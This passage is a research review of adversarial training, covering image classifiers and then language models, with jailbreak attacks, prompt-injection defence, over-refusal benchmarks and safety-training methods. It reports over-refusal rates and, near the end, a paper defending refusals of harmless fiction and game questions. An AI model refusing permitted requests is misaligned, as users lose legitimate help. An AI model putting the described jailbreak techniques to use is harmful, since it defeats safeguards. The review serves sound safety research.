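However, a large network doesn't necessarily learn the complex solution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task with simple and complex features. With a small budget, adversarially trained networks used only the simple features. With a larger budget, a fully robust classifier had to use both kinds, but training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%, chance level for two classes. Size also seems to matter less for the best current models. In the scaling formula by Bartoldson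 and colleagues, network size accounts for less than a tenth of their best model's loss.

### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue, in reply to Tsipras and colleagues, that ordinary image datasets lack the overlap that makes the tradeoff unavoidable. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

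| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget. *OCCAM* (2024) found similar separation on Tiny ImageNet.

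If two classes are more than twice the attack budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.212, or about 54 colour levels. An attacker who moves an image by 8 levels leaves it within 8 levels of its own class and at least 46 from any other, so the label stays correct. The tradeoff theorem doesn't apply to such data because it requires classes that overlap. The classes in the artificial task overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value.

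This reply is weak because it relies on a classifier that knows every possible member of each class. Fifty thousand images are very sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and most of them would probably lie far apart even with random labels. A perfectly robust classifier would then exist for the randomly labelled images too, but it would be useless on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution of images. Some attacked CIFAR-10 images also no longer show their original object, which suggests that the true classes are closer together than the sampled images are.

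In their experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. A standard network classified 100% of the training images and 93.81% of the test images correctly. The robust network therefore fit the clean training images almost perfectly, and nearly all of its extra errors compared with the standard network were on new images.

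A method that helps networks generalise should then reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a version of robust self-training from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for a standard network with dropout. It also raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 51.39% to 55.22%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 under the same attack from 48.58% to 52.32%, but left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.69%. These robust accuracies would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

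### How far the boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson analyze how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary when classes can overlap. They compare the most accurate possible classifier with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack, and let both boundaries take any shape.

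Under attack, an input counts as an error if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or within ε of it. The robust classifier's boundary therefore shifts to become shorter or to pass through regions with less data, but the shift is limited because moving away from the most accurate position adds ordinary errors. For example, suppose inputs lie on a number line and, to the right of the most accurate boundary, class 1 becomes more common while class 0 becomes less common three times as fast. The robust boundary is then half of ε away from the most accurate one.

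Morris and colleagues proved that, in any number of dimensions, the shift is at most a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. These bounds remain useful for images, unlike an earlier bound by Morris and Murray that was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and an ε of 8/255, the earlier expression is 0.999, while √ε is 0.18 and ε is 0.03.

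This result supports Nakkiran's view that a flexible enough classifier can be robust with a limited loss of clean accuracy. It doesn't contradict the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes class densities that vary continuously, whereas the strong feature in their theorem takes only two values. But the result limits how far the boundary moves, not how much accuracy is lost, and its unknown constant could be large.

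Morris and colleagues also extend the result to finite datasets with at least on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that would be more than 10^6,900 images. As stated, then, the theorem removes the limits on network size only for a dataset far too large to collect. The practical requirement may be much lower, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows.

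### Conflicting training signals

Waseda's group looks for the cause in the training process. Many methods penalize a network when its internal representation of an image changes under attack, and the group found that the gradient of this penalty often opposes the gradient of the classification loss. With a simple version of the penalty, the two gradients pointed in opposite directions for more than 40% of the network's weights.

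Waseda and colleagues trace the conflict to the symmetry of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the attacked image's representation towards the clean one, which repairs it, or by moving the clean one towards the attacked one, which damages it. The conflict was strong when they trained with only the damaging half of the penalty, and much weaker with only the repairing half. Their remedy treats the clean representation as fixed, so that only the attacked one moves.

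They also identified a problem with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so averages over a mixed batch suit neither. The second remedy keeps separate averages for the two kinds of image during training. At prediction time, the network uses the averages for attacked images on every input, which works without detecting which images have been attacked.

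The table shows both remedies on a small network, evaluated with AutoAttack at 8/255. Similarity is the cosine between the two gradients. It is negative when the gradients conflict.

| Remedy | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Similarity | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 | 60.23% | 19.66% | 0.00 |
| Fixed clean representation | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 | 61.55% | 20.15% | 0.58 |
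| Separate averages | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 | 62.41% | 22.45% | −0.03 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 | 67.04% | 22.25% | 0.40 |

Conflicting gradients cause only part of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fixing the clean representation raised the similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean and robust accuracy both fell slightly. Using separate averages improved both accuracies and barely changed the similarity. Once the averages were separate, fixing the representation helped, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where it added almost five points of clean accuracy. With both remedies, the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is still more than eight points below that of the standard network.

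Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied a similar conflict between the losses on clean and attacked images. They proved an upper bound on the conflict that grows with the square of the budget. Their method adjusts the gradient from attacked images when it points too far from the gradient from clean images. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.39% to 86.59%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 47.03% to 74.42%.

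The robustness figures are hard to believe. Under PGD at 32/255, four times the 8/255 budget, the new model kept 70.33% accuracy, and even the ordinary adversarially trained model kept 38.77%. Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows suggests a weak attack or hidden gradients. A stronger version of PGD lowered the new model's accuracy to 63.01% at 8/255, so the gain in clean accuracy is better established than the gain in robustness.

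### Extra classes for attacked images

If the training objective lowers clean accuracy, changing what the network must learn should recover some of it. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questions the rule that an attacked image must have the same label as the original. The researchers trained a small CIFAR-10 network with each of four adversarial training methods and attacked the four resulting versions with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of test images, either all four versions withstood the attack or all four failed. All four failed on up to 40% of the attacked images.

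DUCAT gives every class a second version, so a network for CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs instead of 10. A clean image of a cat should mostly count as "cat", and an attacked image as "second cat". Each training label gives some weight to both, because a strict division would teach the network to recognise only the training attack. At prediction time, the system converts "second cat" back to "cat".

Wang's group reports that adding a second version of each class to four existing methods improved both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The robustness result depends on the attack used to test it. A standard gradient attack doesn't account for the conversion of second classes back to the originals, because that happens outside the network. Such an attack may lower the score for "cat" by pushing the image into "second cat", which still counts as "cat". A fair test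 has to look for a change that puts a wrong class above both versions of the right one.

The 40% figure also doesn't prove that the original labels are too strict. The best CIFAR-10 models, trained with ordinary labels on much more data, now withstand AutoAttack on about 74% of test images. Many of the images that always failed must therefore be learnable, but were too hard for a small network trained on 50,000 images.

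### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested whether all of the lost accuracy was needed for robustness. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified images closest to the decision boundary, where a change of less than 0.8/255 could flip the prediction. They then either reduced the training attack on those images to 0.8/255 or left the images unmodified.

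Reducing the attack on images near the boundary hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction raised its clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images instead made robustness fall sharply. Full-strength attacks on images near the boundary therefore lower clean accuracy and add almost no robustness. Wang and Ye's group suggest that such attacks make the boundary more complicated without helping the network learn a pattern that applies to new images.

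Their training method, RAAT, uses a fixed, reduced attack for these images. It also adds a penalty based on two augmented copies of each image:

1. Attack both copies.
2. Blend the two attacked copies.
3. Penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

The method encourages the network's internal response to change gradually as the image changes, as long as the label stays the same. It improved the balance between clean accuracy and robustness over four common training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

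The theory behind the penalty is less certain than the experimental result. In an earlier paper, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) found that successful attacks on a robust network changed its raw scores less than failed attacks did. They concluded that the network had overlearned the images on which attacks succeed. But a small change in scores is enough to flip the predicted class of an image near the decision boundary, so the same pattern could appear without overlearning.

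### Mixing a standard and a robust model

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recovers clean accuracy without further training by combining an existing standard model with an existing robust one. Robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The system can therefore rely on the robust model when it is confident and on the standard model otherwise.

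For each class, the combined score is

(1 − α) × standard model's probability + α × robust model's probability

where α is between one half and 1. MixedNUTS gives the standard model's chosen class a probability of 100%, because that model is often extremely confident when an attack has fooled it, and its confidence carries no useful information. The robust model can then overrule it only if it prefers its own answer by more than (1 − α)/α.

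With α = 0.6, the required lead is 67 percentage points. Suppose that for a clean picture of a dog, the robust model gives 45% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", and the standard model correctly answers "dog". The combined scores are 27% for "cat" and 64% for "dog", so the standard model corrects the robust model's mistake. Now suppose an attacked picture of a cat makes the standard model answer "dog", but the robust model gives 85% to "cat" and 5% to "dog". The combined scores are 51% for "cat" and 43% for "dog", so the system answers "cat".

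Before mixing, MixedNUTS also transforms the robust model's scores with a formula that has only three adjustable parameters and widens the difference between the model's confident and unsure answers. The table compares the results with the current leaders on RobustBench. Bai and colleagues tested the combined system with AutoAttack and with adaptive attacks designed for it.

| Dataset | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Leader, clean | Leader, robust |
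|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-100, mixing raised the robust model's clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered its robustness by 0.87 points. The tradeoff was much worse on CIFAR-10, where the robust model had less clean accuracy to recover. Robustness falls because an attacker can lower the robust model's confidence until the fooled standard model determines the output. The system also has to run two models for every prediction.

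### Which explanations survive

Fragile features are still the best explanation of what a robust model loses. MixedNUTS fits this explanation, because a standard model can supply the missing information where the robust model has low confidence. But on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robustness, which shows that the robust model was far from any unavoidable limit. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers mixtures as well as single models, so mixing could not have produced this result if the robust model had already been at such a limit.

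Lack of data is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, since adding generated images raises clean and robust accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on generated images has higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS, though they tested it only with AutoAttack. Network size also matters, mainly because a small network can't make full use of so much data.

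Flaws in the training objective account for a smaller part of the lost clean accuracy. Separate averages and weaker attacks near the decision boundary both recover clean accuracy without reducing robustness, so some of the lost accuracy wasn't necessary for robustness. The evidence that conflicting gradients are a separate cause is weaker, because removing the conflict on CIFAR-10 didn't help by itself.

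The class separation argument shows only that the usual perturbation budgets don't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets. Because people seem to classify images robustly, Nakkiran assumes that such classifiers exist. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the fragile features that models use. If so, part of the remaining 3.7-point accuracy gap between Wu's transformer and the best standard CIFAR-10 model may be permanent.

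## Language models: hardened refusal and over-refusal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value by 2/255, but an attacker can only swap one token for another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, note that one standard search runs the model hundreds of thousands of times to find a single adversarial prompt, whereas an attack on an image often takes ten steps.

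The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a request without changing what it means.

An attack on a chat model, often called a jailbreak, tries to get a harmful answer instead of a wrong label. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a model that never gives harmful content, whichever prompt asks for it. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges the answers, and it can be wrong. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in some cases most of the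 attacks its grader marked as successful had failed.

### Over-refusal and its benchmarks

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a test of refusal must also include harmless requests. Over-refusal, the counterpart of false abstention, occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. It is most common when the request resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process.

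*XSTest* (2023) introduced a benchmark with 250 handwritten requests of this kind and attributed the refusals to models' oversensitivity to certain words. OR-Bench is much larger, with 1,319 prompts in its hard subset alone. A language model wrote its harmless prompts from harmful seed words, and several other models checked them.

Safety training tends to make models refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients, and the harmful prompts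 and their harmless look-alikes had similar gradients throughout training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found the same overlap in models' internal representations. They trained simple classifiers on these representations to separate harmful from ordinary prompts, and the classifiers labeled most harmless OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

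Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. Before adding any defence, Zhang's group found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, refused 11% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, 44% in another and 65% in OR-Bench's hard subset. These prompts are much harder than typical requests. If 2% of a service's harmless requests resembled XSTest's, a 20-point rise in refusals on them would add only 0.4 refusals per 100 harmless requests. The share of such requests could be far higher for a service that answers medical or security questions.

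### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux's group avoided the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers the model converts a token into, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps the min-max structure of adversarial training.

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal, and an example of a harmful answer.
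2. With the weights fixed, find the change to the request's embeddings, within an l2 limit for each token, that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. Update the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely under that change and the harmful answer less likely.
4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.

If x is the harmful request, δ the change to its embeddings and u an ordinary request, the loss is

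−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | u)

The second term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so the method greatly reduces its effect beyond a cutoff. The third term guards against the model learning to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations, because its loss penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

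CAT took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on adversarial text. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, protection against perturbed embeddings extended to text attacks, both optimised suffixes and prompts rewritten by another model, even though a perturbed embedding usually matches no real token. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against much longer ones.

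Xhonneux's group also found a flaw in earlier evaluations, which ran the safety tests in the model's normal chat format but most usefulness tests without it. With the chat format on, R2D2 often refused harmless requests.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty on the embeddings and reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Changing the penalty's strength made little difference, which the paper attributes to the optimiser rescaling gradients. This makes it harder to judge how much the penalty itself contributes.

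### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, perturbs the model's hidden layers. Sheshadri's group expected this to work better than perturbing embeddings because hidden layers represent text more abstractly. They perturbed four layers of Llama 3 at once, each with its own l2 limit, and only at the prompt positions. The targets were again a refusal and a harmful answer.

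To preserve ordinary behaviour, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses, between the original and the new model's predictions on harmless conversations.

LAT combined with embedding attacks lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for ordinary refusal training. The model seemed to lose little usefulness. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests written by GPT-4.

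### Rewordings that the training set misses

Adversarially trained models can withstand an optimised attack and still fail when someone translates or rewords a request. Hu's group explain this by distinguishing two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation around a given prompt, or the training prompts may not represent what people write. Perturbing the embeddings addresses only the first problem. A reworded request can be far from every training prompt, so training against better attacks on those prompts won't necessarily protect the model from it.

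Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds more varied prompts. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that would naturally come before a given answer, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right, from prompt to answer. Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate many prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training data, kept 16 per behaviour, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600.

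They also proved that, if the loss always lies between −M and M, the average robust loss on generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most 2Mε. Here ε is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a perturbation budget. The theorem is a reason to improve the generator, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model is robust. Nobody has measured ε, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

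The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful behaviours. "Any attack" counts a behaviour as a failure if at least one attack succeeds, including repeated attempts with the plain request. Compliance is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answers. MixAT trains on both text and embedding attacks.

| Training | Optimised suffixes | Automated rewriting | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
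|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

DAT needs both the embedding attack and the generated prompts. Without the embedding attack, random variations still succeed 88% of the time, and CAT, which lacks the generated prompts, fails on 88% of behaviours. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the any-attack success rate to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT, but XSTest compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% for CAT.

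Nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from the "generated prompts" column, where the test attack uses the same diffusion method as the training data. This favours DAT, although the harmful behaviours came from a different benchmark, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. The comparison also leaves out translation, one of the weaknesses that motivated the method.

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in other languages and found that DAT hardly beat LAT. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of Llama 3's answers was 4.12 with DAT, 4.21 with LAT and 9.97 for the original model. Hu's argument that training sets are too narrow is still plausible, but there is little evidence that diffusion-generated prompts cover ordinary rewordings in general.

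More generated prompts improved robustness to prompts of the same kind. As the number per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. The generated images that helped on CIFAR-10 came from every class, but the new prompts are all harmful and paired with refusals, so they give the model no new examples of harmless requests.

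### How much usefulness the training costs

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger loss of accuracy from latent adversarial training than Sheshadri's group had. Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 63.0% to 61.3%, which agrees with Sheshadri's result. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss damage to a model's ability to write out a solution.

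On Llama 2, a score for harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and a score for general conversation fell from 0.63 to 0.19. Sheshadri's group had reported that its version of Llama 2 answered 96% of harmless requests. The two groups used different requests, and differences in the system prompt or model version might also explain some of the gap.

Le's group proposes training on 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care", even when an attack perturbs its hidden layers. On Llama 3, this lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes from 27% to zero and kept GSM8K accuracy at 73.7%. On Llama 2, the success rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

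The new method also refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 99.6% for LAT. Both models refuse nearly everything in that test, although Le and colleagues describe the difference as better calibration. The same Llama 3 model scored 0.99 on ordinary harmless requests, so a high usefulness score doesn't rule out severe over-refusal.

*SecPO* (2026) found no benefit from training with embedding attacks on a related task, defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on fixed text examples, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six versions trained with embedding attacks. In one of those six, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered the success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on a harder version of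 MMLU from 45.2% to 25.9%.

### Reducing over-refusal directly

In safety training, Zhang's group gave less weight to harmful examples whose representations resemble those of harmless look-alikes. They also trained the model to refuse after the start of a harmful answer as well as immediately, so that it has more context for the decision. The table gives averages across their attacks and across three over-refusal benchmarks. RB is an earlier defence that also changes the model's representations.

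| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| | RB | 5.5% | 76.0% |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| | RB | 4.0% | 81.1% |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| | RB | 7.9% | 64.9% |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 17.1% | 14.8% |

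The method lowered both attack success and over-refusal on Llama 3, so the original model could be made more resistant to attacks without refusing more harmless requests. It changed almost nothing on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in training, which may explain some of the improvement on that benchmark, but Llama 3's over-refusal also fell from 44% to 25% on FalseReject, which they didn't use in training.

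Lu's group adds a stage before safety training to push apart the model's representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, so that learning to refuse the harmful ones has less effect on the harmless ones. On Llama 3, compliance with OR-Bench's harmless prompts rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 56% to 51%. The safety tests used fixed sets of harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the method withstands an attack designed to defeat it.

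Another weakness of earlier latent training methods is that they usually push the model towards one fixed harmful answer, so it trains on only a narrow range of failures. In October 2026, Chen's group published a target-free method that learns many perturbations together and rewards them for changing the model's later layers strongly and in different ways. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under all these perturbations and to keep its original answers to harmless requests. In an ablation, 64 varied perturbations worked as well as the full set of 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

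The next table averages their harmfulness scores over seven kinds of attack. Usefulness is the average score on three academic tests.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | OR-Bench refusals | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| | LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
| | DAT | 6.3 | 27.4% | 63.0 |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
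| | LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1 |
| | DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 75.8 |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| | LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
| | DAT | 10.9 | 3.3% | 57.3 |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

The target-free method has the lowest harmfulness on all three models, and its largest advantage is against attacks that use computer code. But it roughly doubles over-refusal on Llama and Qwen and more than triples it on Mistral. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts but of the same kind, so over-refusal could be higher on other benchmarks.

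### What smoothing can certify

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to tokens, so the l2 certificates for images don't transfer to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) builds on randomized ablation, which hides random parts of the input in each of many copies and takes a majority vote over the results. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each copy keeps a random 20, and an attacker replaces any five. About 59% of the copies contain none of the five, so the attack can change at most 41% of the votes. If more than about 91% of the original prompt's copies led to a refusal, a majority still will after the attack.

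That guarantee covers only a limited number of replaced tokens, so it doesn't apply to a paraphrase that replaces most of them. A model that reliably refuses 20-token fragments may well refuse many harmless ones too.

Robey (2025) describes SmoothLLM in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. It randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates fall gradually, and replaced this assumption with a limit on the probability that an attack succeeds. The new certificate is more realistic, but it relies on measurements of known attacks and doesn't cover every possible prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that SmoothLLM increases refusals of harmless prompts.

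For models that accept both pictures and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies answers against changes to the picture only.

### How far the image results carry over

The image results carry over best when a language model works as a classifier. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to label film reviews as positive or negative. Optimised suffixes fooled the undefended classifier 97% of the time. LAT cut this rate to 2% but reduced clean accuracy from 98% to 95%, while CAT cut the rate to 8% with no loss of clean accuracy. The suffix leaves the review intact, so the correct label stays the same, as it does for a slightly altered image.

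When language models give open-ended answers, adversarial training still protects them against the kinds of perturbation used in training, but much less against others, just as an image classifier trained against one norm is less protected against attacks that use another. The harm to ordinary performance is harder to measure, because a model can keep its MMLU score while losing mathematical ability or refusing many more harmless requests. Nearly all these results come from open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, so the losses may be larger or smaller in today's leading models.

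Part of the tradeoff may be permanent, because a novelist and an attacker can send the same words, and no training method can make the model answer one and refuse the other without other information about the user. The artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues had the same limit, since identical inputs could come from either class. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against an adaptive attacker. The defended model answered more than 60% of XSTest's harmless factual questions but refused more than 70% of the harmless questions that involved figurative language, fictional characters or games. The paper defends these refusals on the grounds that attackers often use fictional settings.
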